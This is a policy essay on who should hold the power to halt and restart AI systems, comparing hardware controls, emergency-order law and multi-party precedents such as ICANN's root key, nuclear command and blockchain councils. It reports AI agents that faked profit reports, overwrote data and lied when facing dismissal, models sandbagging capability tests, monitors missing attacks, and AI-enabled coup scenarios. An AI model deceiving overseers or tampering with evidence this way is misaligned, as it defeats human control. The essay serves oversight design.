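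Engineers have built compact circuits for checking signatures and generating random numbers, but Petrie does not report a finished chip. Nobody has shown that thousands of these circuits work together inside an AI processor or withstand a determined attack. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 hardware controls on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", based on published work rather than his own tests.

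| Control | How far it has got, according to Ansari |
|---|---|
| Signed firmware and remote checks on Nvidia's H100 chip | Already sold, but designed to protect cloud customers from one another |
| Off-switches built into chips | Technically plausible, but no working prototype |
| Switching off chips remotely | Needs research; politically speculative |
| Training runs that start only with several parties' signatures | Speculative, with no prototype |

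Ansari lists two open questions about controls that need several signatures: who would choose the signatories, and what happens when one does not respond. Under renewal, silence counts as refusal, so a designer would have to answer the second question before building anything.

Ansari also doubts that Petrie's circuits can stay as small as 40,000 transistors once they include protection against electrical tampering and attempts to read secrets from their power use. But if each circuit were three times as large, 10,000 of them would use only about 1.5% of the transistors on an H100, so the extra size probably would not rule out the design. It is harder to tell whether the protection would work, because testing it requires a chip to attack.

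Even a successful design would take years to have much effect. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years for such chips to become widespread. Chips already in data centres would keep working without licences.

Chip-importing countries are unlikely to accept hardware that a foreign power can switch off, and Ansari points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency, a common model for AI treaties, has no power to disable a nuclear plant remotely. One proposal would require all, or a majority, of a group of governments to approve licences. If ten governments had to agree unanimously, any one of them could shut down every licensed chip in the world by refusing approval. If only six had to agree, five would have to refuse to cause the same shutdown.

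### Preventing abuse of an easy halt

A halt that one party can order alone needs limits on how long it lasts and how it is used. Perez would let public authorities order companies that run AI infrastructure to stop an activity in an emergency. The authority would name the activity, give its reasons, and state the conditions for resuming and who may certify that they have been met. The order would expire after a short period unless the authority showed again that it was necessary, and those affected would get a prompt review.

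The US Clean Air Act offers a precedent for emergency orders that expire. When a lawsuit isn't practicable, the federal regulator can issue an order that takes effect immediately and lasts up to 60 days. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for ending it. It gives the Secretary of Homeland Security five days to answer a company's request for reconsideration. That might be acceptable for a long halt, but a one-hour halt would end well before the answer was due. For the purchasing agent, the other holders' vote therefore has to serve as the fast review, and an outside reviewer can examine any halt they extend.

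A holder can get around an expiry date by ordering the same halt again. In 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig explosion, the US Department of the Interior imposed a six-month ban on deepwater drilling. A court blocked the ban as too sweeping, so the department withdrew it and issued another to the same effect. An appeals court later ruled that this was not contempt, because the injunction covered only the first ban. A temporary halt can also do permanent damage if customers or equipment go elsewhere. During this period, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and drilling permits fell sharply, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

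Once a halt has lapsed, a second one based on the same facts should need three approvals from the start, while a holder with new evidence could still act alone. This would work better than limiting each holder to one halt a day, which would still let five holders take turns and keep the agent off for five hours. The rule is one reason to require a written explanation for every halt, since otherwise nobody can tell whether a second halt is based on new evidence.

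Penalties do only a little to deter halts made in bad faith. Activating a British train alarm without reasonable cause is an offence punishable by a fine, yet one rail company counted 219 malicious activations in 2018. People authorised to halt an AI system are easier to identify than train passengers, so the group could take away someone's right to act alone after a bad-faith halt. It should not do so after an honest mistake, because people would then hesitate when an alarm is genuine.

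### What a restart should require

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX shows that restarting can require much more evidence than stopping. On 13 March 2019, after two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) barred US airlines from flying the aircraft and closed US airspace to it. According to Perez, the agency acted within days of the second crash, before anyone had made a finding about its cause. The order still allowed for a safe stop by letting planes already in the air complete their "soonest planned landing".

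The FAA lifted the order 20 months later, on 18 November 2020. By then it had decided on changes to the flight-control software and new pilot training, and it required every aircraft to have the specified corrections before flying again. The return depended on proof that the risk was gone. The original order had set no return date and had not required the accident investigation to finish first.

One agency made both decisions, so a single holder can require different evidence for stopping and restarting. More signatures may add little if the holders have nothing new to examine. If the grounding had expired automatically after 60 days, airlines could have flown the planes unrepaired. Automatic expiry suits the first, hasty halt, but once several holders have confirmed a serious danger, the system should stay off until someone shows that it is safe.

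Some faults don't require taking a system out of service. When the American road-safety regulator recalled two million Teslas in 2023 over their Autosteer feature, the company sent a software update that added driver alerts and restrictions, and the cars stayed on the road.

Before reissuing the purchasing agent's credentials, the holders should understand the failure well enough to judge the repair, even if some details remain unclear. Someone who didn't write the repair should test it against that failure and variations on it. The holders also need to know that no old orders are still waiting to run. They could then restore access in steps, as happened with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The agent might first read the supplier's catalogue, then place orders of up to ten cases, and finally return to its limit of 40.

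Most of this evidence, such as the supplier's delivery records, should come from outside the agent. Perez describes an experiment in which AI agents that managed finances and faced dismissal faked profit reports, overwrote the original data and denied it when questioned. Other studies have found that models can deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities. The situations were artificial, but the results are a good reason to keep logs where the agent can't change them.

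The agent should also return with new credentials. Someone may have copied the old ones during the incident, and reviving them would let that person back in. A forgotten sub-agent or a queued job might still hold a token that depends on them. The old permissions may also have been part of the problem, and new credentials let the holders set narrower limits. Anyone reading the logs can then tell which actions came after the restart. If an old credential turns up in a request, the service can refuse it and raise an alarm.

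## What do multi-party controls in other fields show?

There is no published example of shared control among commercial AI models, so the best evidence on how it holds up over the years comes from the key that secures the internet's naming system, the command of nuclear weapons, and the emergency councils that oversee some blockchains.

### The key to the internet's root

When someone types a web address, software called a resolver looks up the matching numerical address in the Domain Name System. Many resolvers use digital signatures to check that nobody has forged the answer, and the chain of signatures starts from one root key. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the naming system, keeps copies of this key in two guarded facilities, one in California and one in Virginia.

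The *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) from IANA, the part of ICANN that looks after the root, requires three of seven "crypto officers" to take part in using the key. Each facility has its own seven officers. Another seven people hold shares that can unlock a backup if every device holding the key fails, and five of them must take part. None of these 21 people may be affiliated with ICANN, PTI (the ICANN affiliate that operates the key) or Verisign (which maintains the root's records). According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*, the fourteen current officers live in thirteen countries, including Zimbabwe, Chile and Sri Lanka, and only one lives in the United States.

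The officers are unpaid volunteers, and their job is mostly to witness. About four times a year, some of them travel to one of the facilities for a ceremony that follows a published script and is streamed live online. They help switch on the device, watch how the staff use it, and can object. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* allows IANA to dismiss an officer who does not attend at least one ceremony a year. The people with backup shares must prove every year that they still have them.

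Each ceremony normally produces three months of signatures, and no signature may be valid for more than 21 days. If the signatures ran out, resolvers that check them would start rejecting genuine answers. The ceremony is therefore a kind of renewal-based authorization, and an accidental lapse is at least as worrying as misuse.

In February 2020, the day before a ceremony in California, a safe would not open even though its lock indicated that the combination was correct. *Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020) describes how a locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days, setting off the lock's defences against burglars as he worked. Davies, who runs IANA, worried that the officers would have to fly home before the safe was open. Under a 3-of-7 rule, a ceremony can go ahead unless at least five officers are absent or unwilling, but one broken lock delayed this one by four days.

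The pandemic was a harder test. ICANN had spread the officers around the world to make collusion difficult, and by April 2020 their distance from one another was the main obstacle to getting three of them into a room. Four of the seven officers sent their credentials to four ICANN employees in the Los Angeles area, who stood in while the officers took part by video. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* says only seven people would be in the facility. The ceremony produced nine months of signatures instead of three, so that nobody would need to meet again that year.

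When ICANN first suggested using the credentials without their holders present, Myasoedov (2020) objected on a mailing list that this would "shatter confidence" in the whole model. The objection was reasonable, because for one ceremony, employees of a single organization held more than enough credentials to use the key, and the outsiders could only watch and complain. But the outsiders and anyone else watching could see everything, so secret misuse would still have been difficult.

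The design mainly guards against secret access. ICANN has always been able to bypass the officers if it acts openly. Each officer keeps the key to a deposit box, but the box and the smart card inside it are in ICANN's facility. If the officers can't come, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) lets staff drill the boxes open on film, or make a temporary root key if they can't get into either facility. The PIN adds little protection, since the published policy sets it to 11223344 for every card. Davies explains that ICANN can replace the root key if it detects an intrusion, so it most fears access that nobody notices.

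Replacing the key is slow, however, because a vast number of separately run resolvers have to learn the new one. ICANN and Verisign postponed the first replacement from 2017 to 2018 because confusing data left them unsure whether resolvers were ready. ICANN generated another new key in 2023 but had to retire it because the devices protecting it had reached the end of their manufacturer's support, according to Wessels and Arends's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026). Twenty-one people on several continents had been relying on the same ageing equipment. The current key went out to resolvers in January 2025 and took over on 11 October 2026. Four days later, ICANN announced that the change had finished as planned, though it was still assessing reports of affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS.

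IANA's ceremony is a good model for restoring an AI system's access or renewing a long permission, when there are days to spare and outsiders can check that everyone followed the procedure. It doesn't suit an urgent halt, because IANA's policy requires only that the organisation be able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice. The officers check the staff against a script. People with the power to halt an AI would have a harder task, because they would have to judge disputed facts about what an agent had done, often from records that a company wanted to keep private.

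Holders could renew an AI system's permission without constant meetings by approving several renewals at once and having a custodian release them one by one, as ICANN did with its batches of signatures covering nine months. But the custodian could then act alone to stop the system, by withholding the next renewal, or to keep it running after the holders had changed their minds.

### Nuclear weapons and the always/never problem

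In the United States, many people must cooperate to launch a nuclear weapon, but only the president can order it. He does not need the agreement of his military advisers or Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020). This power rests largely on policy tradition. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces its first written form to a 1948 National Security Council document, which left the decision to the chief executive "when he considers such decision to be required". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on nuclear communications cites an estimate that some 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space now support this power.

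Nuclear command systems have to solve what Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, calls the "always/never dilemma". The weapons must always work when the president orders their use, or they will not deter anyone, but they must never go off otherwise, whether through accident, theft or a rogue officer's decision. Feaver (2017) told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, that leaders have wrestled with nuclear command for more than 70 years. The two demands conflict because almost anything that makes an unauthorised launch harder, such as another lock or signature, can also fail when the order is genuine. Shutting down AI systems involves the same conflict, since safeguards against wrongful halts can also cause missed ones.

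Below the president, the system leans towards "never". Under the two-person rule, as PolicyRisk summarises it, at least two authorised people must act together, and no individual below the president can use a weapon alone. Coded locks keep a weapon from arming unless someone enters a code that its crew does not normally have. A thief or a deranged officer would therefore need both an accomplice and the code.

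These measures check whether an order is genuine, not whether it is wise. PBS's *Ex-general says nuclear launch order can be refused* (2017) reports that Robert Kehler, a retired general who once commanded US nuclear forces, told the same committee that the armed forces must follow legal orders and refuse illegal ones, including nuclear ones. Under that rule, an officer has no right to refuse a lawful order because it seems reckless. The two people at the bottom of the chain are therefore not holders as in a k-of-n vote, because a holder is free to say no.

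Officials who distrusted a president have sometimes tried to add a second approver informally. James Schlesinger, defence secretary in Richard Nixon's last days as president, later said he had told commanders to check with him before acting on unusual orders from the White House. The journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa reported that General Mark Milley, then the country's most senior officer, told colleagues in January 2021 to involve him in any nuclear launch. Neither man had the authority to block an order. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) cites a memo to Congress that September in which Milley wrote that the decision belongs to the president. An improvised veto is worse than either a formal one or none, because nobody can know beforehand whether it will hold.

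Reformers have proposed formal checks on a president's power to use nuclear weapons. In 2017 Ted Lieu, now the sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, and Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill that would have barred a president from using nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised it. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman of Columbia University suggested a quicker check, in which the defence secretary would confirm that an order was valid and the attorney general would confirm that it was lawful.

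The usual objection to requiring a second person's approval is that a president may have only minutes to respond to incoming missiles. An enemy who knows that two people must agree can also try to kill or cut off one of them. If the second approver could be reached in time on, say, nineteen occasions out of twenty, the rule would block one justified order in twenty, a high failure rate for a weapon that is supposed to always work. According to *Senate Examines Launch Authority* (Reif, 2017), all three witnesses at the 2017 hearing argued that the system already had layers of safeguards and urged Congress to be careful about changing it.

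This argument is strong for retaliation but much weaker for a first strike, because a president who is starting a war usually has more time than one responding to an attack. The better objection to Betts and Waxman's version is that both new approvers would work for the president, who could dismiss either of them for refusing. Congress is independent of the president, but it is slow and can't easily keep a debate secret.

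Applying this to AI takes some care. Firing a weapon is drastic and final, so it makes sense to require checks first, but halting an AI agent is usually less dangerous than letting it run. Lieu's two bills are therefore consistent, though one would take a decision away from a single official and the other would give one official the power to decide. The nuclear comparison is closer where a halt could itself kill people, as in a hospital or on a power grid.

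The two-person rule transfers well to the people who carry out a halt. A model provider could require two engineers to confirm that an order is authentic before they switch anything off. This would prevent a forged message or one angry employee from causing a halt, but it would not establish whether the order was justified.

### Emergency councils on blockchains

A blockchain is a shared record of who owns what that many separately run computers keep in sync. Programs on it hold and move money automatically, so a flaw can cause large losses before people can agree on a response. Some blockchain projects have therefore given a small council the power to intervene. These councils are probably the closest example of a multi-party halt on software that acts by itself.

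Arbitrum, a network built on top of the larger Ethereum blockchain, has a Security Council of twelve members. Nine must approve any emergency action, which can change the network's software immediately, according to *Security Council AIP*, ChainSecurity's audit of a proposed rule change. Before the change, seven members could approve a routine upgrade, but it took effect only after waiting periods of three, seven and three days, which gave users time to withdraw their money if they disliked it. The proposal raised that threshold to nine as well, and Tally, a website where Arbitrum's voters decide on proposals, lists it as executed.

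Members of Arbitrum's Security Council receive $5,000 a month in the project's own currency. Under the project's description of their duties, *Security Council Members*, they should come from different organisations, regions and time zones, approve actions from a dedicated device, be reachable in an emergency and take part in drills. ICANN's officers must also be independent, but they aren't expected to be on call overnight.

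The Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which sells readable names for blockchain accounts, gives its council far less power and a lower threshold. Four of its eight members can cancel a proposal that threatens the organisation, such as one that would let an attacker empty its treasury, but they can do nothing else. ENS reasons that a higher threshold would make coordination harder, while a lower one would leave the organisation exposed if someone compromised a few members.

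The table applies the earlier binomial formula to these thresholds. The last two columns give the chance that too few holders approve a justified action if each independently approves it 90% or 70% of the time, respectively.

| Action | Threshold | Refusals that block it | Failure if 9 in 10 approve | Failure if 7 in 10 approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use ICANN's root key | 3 of 7 | 5 | 0.02% | 2.9% |
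| Recover the root key's backup | 5 of 7 | 3 | 2.6% | 35% |
| Change Arbitrum's software in an emergency | 9 of 12 | 4 | 2.6% | 51% |
| Cancel an ENS proposal | 4 of 8 | 5 | 0.04% | 5.8% |

Arbitrum's rule works only if nearly all members are reachable, which is why they are paid and do drills. If members took ten minutes to respond on average and all eventually approved, the ninth approval would arrive after about 13 minutes. The high threshold makes sense because the council can rewrite the software and so, in principle, redirect the money that depends on it. A council that can only cancel something is less dangerous if the wrong people control it, so ENS can let half its members act. The same reasoning favours a lower threshold for pausing an AI agent than for changing what it is allowed to do.

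In October 2022, quickly pausing a blockchain network limited the losses from a theft. An attacker exploited a flaw in a "bridge", a program that moves money between blockchains, and obtained about two million coins, worth more than $500 million, on BNB Chain, a network associated with the exchange Binance. The network's team contacted its 26 active validators, the operators whose computers approve new entries, one by one and asked them to stop. They did so within hours, while most of the coins were still on the network. Binance first estimated that $100 million to $110 million had been moved off it.

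BNB Chain had no emergency council, so operators in different time zones had to improvise a vote to halt the network. A prepared vote might have saved more money. The halt worked partly because there were so few validators and they were willing to listen to one team, which critics of the network would call a weakness. It also froze every honest user's transactions, not just the thief's.

### Ronin and Bybit

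In two of the largest thefts in the industry's history, the systems required several approvals and received all of them. The FBI attributed both thefts to North Korea.

Ronin was a network built for the online game Axie Infinity. In 2022, its bridge would release funds if five of nine validators approved. The game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran four of the nine. A fifth belonged to the Axie DAO, an organisation of the game's community, which had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf a few months earlier to cope with a rush of users. That arrangement ended, but nobody revoked the permission. An attacker who broke into Sky Mavis's systems could therefore sign for all five validators, and took more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency.

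A theft was supposed to require compromising five parties, but the attacker needed to compromise only one. Cancelling the old permission would have left the attacker one approval short, but a single break-in would still have yielded four of the five. Nobody noticed the theft for six days. Sky Mavis then raised the threshold to eight of nine validators, which makes theft harder but lets any two validators block every withdrawal. Giving the four keys exposed in the break-in to four unrelated organisations would have addressed the cause more directly.

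In February 2025, attackers took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, without stealing its signers' keys. They tampered with an outside supplier's web page that the signers used to review transactions. The page showed the routine transfer the signers expected from one of the exchange's own wallets. Several of them, including the chief executive, approved it, but the transaction they actually signed gave the attackers control of the wallet.

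Every signature was genuine, and another signer looking at the same page would very likely have signed too. The page misled everyone at once, like the forged log in the earlier arithmetic. Splitting the keys among different companies would not have helped if they had all used that page.

An AI halt or restart could go wrong in the same way. Suppose five key holders approve orders through the same website. The page shows "restore read access to the supplier's catalogue", but the order they sign restores access to the bank account. At least one required approval should come through software from a different supplier, on a separate device that decodes the order independently and displays it in plain words.

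### Counting the independent approvals

The security of a threshold of k approvals depends on the smallest number of people, companies or systems an attacker must win over to get them, which can be less than k. That number was one at Ronin, because one company controlled five validators' signatures, and one at Bybit, because the signers relied on one page for their information. It was also one for the root key in April 2020, if ICANN had been willing to misuse its employees' custody of the credentials in public.

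Suppose any three of the five holders can restore access for the wholesaler's agent. The wholesaler is short of staff and lets the software firm approve on its behalf. The software firm now controls two of the three approvals and needs only one other party to agree. If the auditor also signs in through an account that the software firm administers, the firm can restore access alone. Checking only the signatures would not reveal this, because the rule still requires three of five and the approvals still come from three different keys.

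Such arrangements develop gradually, usually for good reasons, so the parties have to check for them periodically. ICANN checks each year that its backup holders still have their shares. A similar check for an AI agent should also cover who else can use each holder's key, who can reset it, which software displays the orders, and where the facts in those orders come from. Permission to sign for someone else should expire automatically, which Ronin's did not.

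The number of people or components needed to block an action also has to be counted, and it may differ from the number needed to approve one. The California lock could prevent a ceremony on its own, though it could never have approved one. A shared alert service could likewise block a halt.

ICANN deals with that danger by allowing its staff to bypass absent officers. This brings back the always/never problem, because staff could also use the bypass when the officers are available. ICANN limits the risk by filming the bypass, telling the officers and holding a proper ceremony once they can attend. The holders of an AI system's credentials could adopt similar conditions. Any access restored by an emergency bypass should also be narrow, such as reading records or running a hospital's minimum service, and should lapse within days unless enough of the real holders approve it.

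## Which parties should hold the power over frontier AI models?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Shutting one down can affect hospitals, banks and software firms in many countries at once, so who holds that power matters more than it does for an AI agent that handles a wholesaler's purchasing. No party is good at everything the job requires. The companies that know most about a model usually earn money from it, while courts and outside evaluators have less at stake but know less about the model and take longer to act.

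### Four arrangements called shared control

People use "shared control" for arrangements that give a second party anything from a right to advise to a right to refuse. In the table, an official wants to halt a model, and the rules give a second party a role in the decision.

| Arrangement | If the other party objects | If the other party never answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The halt goes ahead | The halt goes ahead | The Commerce Secretary under the AI Kill Switch Act |
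| Veto | No halt | The halt goes ahead | A permanent member of the UN Security Council, whose abstention does not block a resolution |
| Joint approval | No halt | No halt | The two-person rule for nuclear weapons |
| Later review | The halt begins, but the reviewer may end it | The halt continues | The federal appeals court under the AI Kill Switch Act |

The AI Kill Switch Act combines consultation with later review. Under the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, a company's request for reconsideration is automatically denied if the Secretary of Homeland Security doesn't answer within five days. The company then depends on the court, and the model will have been off for days before a judge reads the case.

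### Eight candidates compared

| Candidate | Knowledge | Speed | Incentives | Accountability | Exposure to pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the model best, its effects less well | Minutes | Earns money while the model runs | Courts, regulators, shareholders | Governments, investors, big customers |
| Government agency | Has company reports and intelligence | Hours | Wants to avoid blame; may have political motives | Legislature and courts | Elected leaders, lobbyists |
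| Court | Has what the parties file | Days to years | Little stake in the result | Published reasons, appeals | Low, but relies on others to obey |
| Independent evaluator | Knows what the developer shows it | Weeks | Needs a good reputation and continued access | Contract, board, donors | The developer can end its access |
| Cloud operator | Sees accounts and traffic, rarely their purpose | Minutes | Earns fees; may invest in or compete with the developer | Contracts and general law | Governments, largest tenants |
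| Customer | Sees harm in its own work first | Minutes, for its own use | Needs the service but fears liability | Its clients and regulators | The supplier it depends on |
| International body | Has what states disclose | Days to months | Follows its members' interests | Member states | Powerful members |
| Automated monitor | Screens every request sent through it | Seconds | None, but its settings reflect its operator's | Whoever runs it | Attackers, and anyone who can edit its settings |

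The developer's engineers can act within minutes and know which parts of the system to stop first. But Perez worries that developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also design the tests, interpret the results and decide how much outsiders may examine, even though they could lose money and reputation if the model is shut down. The developer's knowledge may also become less reliable as models improve. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy concedes that AI systems might one day do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments and might be good at hiding evidence, so it calls for very high standards of evidence. Perez replies that a high standard would do little to protect against a model that can tamper with the evidence.

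A cloud operator can switch off servers just as quickly, but its motives are harder to judge. As an investor in Anthropic, Amazon had a reason to keep quiet about Fable 5, so its warning deserves some weight. A cloud operator that sold a rival model would have a reason to speak up, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was acting for safety or commercial reasons.

Customers often notice trouble before the developer does. Perez contrasts them with airlines, which don't build their aircraft but employ engineers and analyse flight data, so they can argue with the manufacturer. A hospital that uses an AI model has no similar means of challenging the developer. Perez would leave the decision with the authorities but give customers' evidence more weight. Under his proposed changes to EU law, customers could read the developer's testing records and would report serious incidents to the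 authority and the developer at the same time. If a customer provided credible evidence, the authority would have to investigate and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. This seems about right, because customers see one part of the problem very clearly but not the whole.

Courts are the most independent candidates but among the slowest. Lin's final ruling in the Pentagon case came six months after Hegseth announced the designation. Judges can issue temporary orders much faster, but someone has to bring them evidence first, so a court is better suited to extending or ending a halt than to starting one.

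An automated monitor is fast enough to begin a halt, but it makes mistakes. Anthropic's monitor missed many simulated attacks, and anyone who learns what triggers a monitor can use it to stop a competitor's work. Automated monitors are therefore suited to narrow pauses that a person soon reviews.

### Can embedded evaluators halt anything?

On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that AI laboratories let independent evaluators work inside them, with the same access as employees and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match it. The commitments are voluntary, rest on contracts, and do not give evaluators the power to halt a model.

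The arrangements since then fit that description. In October, Anthropic gave employee-level access to METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR and three other organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice, then publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the work but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge, because OpenAI decides what access each evaluation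 needs.

An earlier METR review shows how a developer's control over publication can limit outside checking. METR studied about eleven weeks of Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models at certain tasks roughly twice as fast as a year before. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions limited how much detail METR could give. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would show competitors how to go faster. That is a respectable reason, but it still leaves readers unable to check the figures themselves.

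Evaluators could in principle be given a vote on whether to halt a model. They would see an alarm at about the same time as the developer's staff, and they don't earn money when the model runs. The evaluator METR is funded by donations and refuses payment from the companies it assesses, although it accepts access to their models and free use of them.

The main practical objection to giving the evaluators a vote on emergency halts is that their team is too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell, a security consultant, says six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory, and points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes four or five full-time staff, so a team of six would have little time left for evaluation. A vote might also make employees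 less candid with the evaluators, since any conversation could lead to the product being shut down.

Public bodies haven't gone much further. The EU's scientific panel of independent experts can issue an alert about a general-purpose model, but the European Commission decides whether to act. Perez wants outside evaluators to have legal rights to inspect models, contest a developer's findings and get an answer from the supervising authority. They could then force the authority to make a decision, but the decision would still be the authority's.

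### The case for a government power

On 10 June 2026, two days before Lutnick's letter, Amodei argued for government authority in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which are useful but can kill many people if built or operated badly. He wants qualified third parties to test the largest models and the government to be able to "block or deter" the deployment of any that present unacceptable risks. This power would cover only risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. He also asks for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

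Amodei accepts the common objection that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs. He says nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so Anthropic supported disclosure rules instead of a detailed law that might have regulated the wrong things. He thinks Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find software flaws has since shown that the danger is real.

According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a company page with the same title as the essay, the rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations by developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* adds that each developer would have to hire an evaluator with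 no financial ties to it, under a rating and assignment system intended to stop companies from choosing the most lenient one.

This power would mostly be used to block models before release. Amodei says the government should also be able to reverse a release, but testing, assessment and a decision take much longer than an agent needs to do damage. Anthropic's page lists infrastructure for containing or shutting down runaway systems as a subject that needs more research.

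Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, later made the opposite criticism. He objects that a draft bill Anthropic gave to Congress sets an enormously high bar for the executive branch to block a model and would override significant parts of state law. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays this objection and Amodei's reply, which lists decisions that cost the company money, such as delaying Mythos and refusing the Pentagon's terms. Those decisions are evidence of sincerity but are irrelevant to whether the draft's bar is too high. Anthropic's own page says federal law should override state law only if it is at least as strong as the company's framework, which is a fair standard for judging the draft.

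Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, wants a power over models already in use, and his main example is the June order. Officials used a "blunt trade instrument" because they had no defined thresholds and no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. He compares his bill to the laws under which American agencies take contaminated food, hazardous toys and defective cars off the market. The analogy supports some public power, but it assumes that an agency can recognise a defect. A food inspector can test a sample without trusting the manufacturer, whereas Perez finds that regulators are only beginning to build the capacity to evaluate AI models, so for now they rely heavily on the developer's account.

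Public opinion gives Lieu only limited support. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026) cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to be able to shut their systems down. Supporting that requirement is different from supporting Homeland Security's power to order a shutdown. Klaassen and Frazier cite another poll, in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity and half wanted development paused. People with these worries can still disagree about whom to trust with the power to halt AI, and Klaassen and Frazier complain that lawmakers have left this unclear.

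### The case against it

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion. He is probably right about the order itself, because the Secretary may act only after determining that an incident has occurred, and an intrusion can be over in minutes. But the duty to maintain the controls doesn't depend on an order, and a company that has built and tested a way to shut down its model can use it without waiting for one. Someone who accepts Thierer's point could therefore support the bill's requirement to maintain the controls but oppose the Secretary's power to order their use.

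Thierer also expects companies to do only the legal minimum, when they might otherwise have competed on safety. This happens in some industries, but it is a weak argument against setting a minimum, because the developers' published frameworks don't provide for halting a running model.

His worry about abuse is harder to answer. He calls a mandated switch over an information technology "extraordinarily dangerous" if abused and sees a threat to free speech. Congress considered emergency powers over the internet in 2010, but the effort failed partly because people feared for free speech and did not want to create a single point of failure. The R Street Institute similarly argued that after the June order, any later administration can use the same tool against any company it finds inconvenient.

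Lieu's best reply is that the government already has this power in a worse form. His bill would at least require a defined incident, a proportionate response, a report to Congress and a route to court. But the bill doesn't limit export controls, so an official who couldn't show that an incident had occurred could still send another letter like Lutnick's. The bill would protect companies from arbitrary halts only if it also limited that use of export controls. This is one reason to take seriously Rozenshtein's call for Congress to set standards and a process for the whole field.

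Thierer also argues that the switch could put American companies at a disadvantage because American law doesn't bind Chinese developers. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, says the opposite: "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." Both claims are predictions, and each may hold for different buyers. An American hospital may well prefer a model that someone can reliably stop, while a foreign ministry may avoid one that an American official can switch off without the ministry's consent.

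Others object that attackers could target a mandatory shutdown switch. An opinion article in CyberScoop compares it to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device promoted by the US government in the 1990s that would have let officials decode private messages. The article proposes that Congress instead require adversarial testing, stronger security and clear liability. The comparison is only partly fair, because the bill leaves the controls with the company and gives officials no direct access to its servers. A stolen decryption key also exposes secrets permanently, whereas a company can usually restart a model halted by a forged order. Still, a forged halt during a cyberattack, or in a hospital with no fallback, could do lasting harm. That risk is a good reason to avoid any switch that officials could operate remotely, and to check every order through a separate channel.

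### Concentrating power

A halt can protect people from a government or company that misuses AI, but it can also help such a government or company. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. Leaders have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and some may refuse. AI systems loyal to one leader would remove that obstacle. Davidson and colleagues also warn of systems with hidden loyalties and of a few people gaining exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities.

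Amodei similarly worries that neither governments nor companies can safely hold such powerful systems without checks on both. For fully autonomous weapons, he suggests that a court or legal review panel might have the power to switch them off, so that someone outside the chain of command could stop an unlawful order.

This argument is a reason not to let any one party halt other systems while its own keep running. Orders under the AI Kill Switch Act would go to companies, so the military's own copies of Claude would keep running unless the government stopped them itself. In a long halt, officials could have a model that nobody else was allowed to use. The power to restore access carries the same danger, because whoever holds it decides who gets the strongest model first. In June, the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of organisations it had approved, while everyone else waited.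 There is no sign that anyone planned this to gain power, but a less scrupulous government could use the same procedure to favour its allies.

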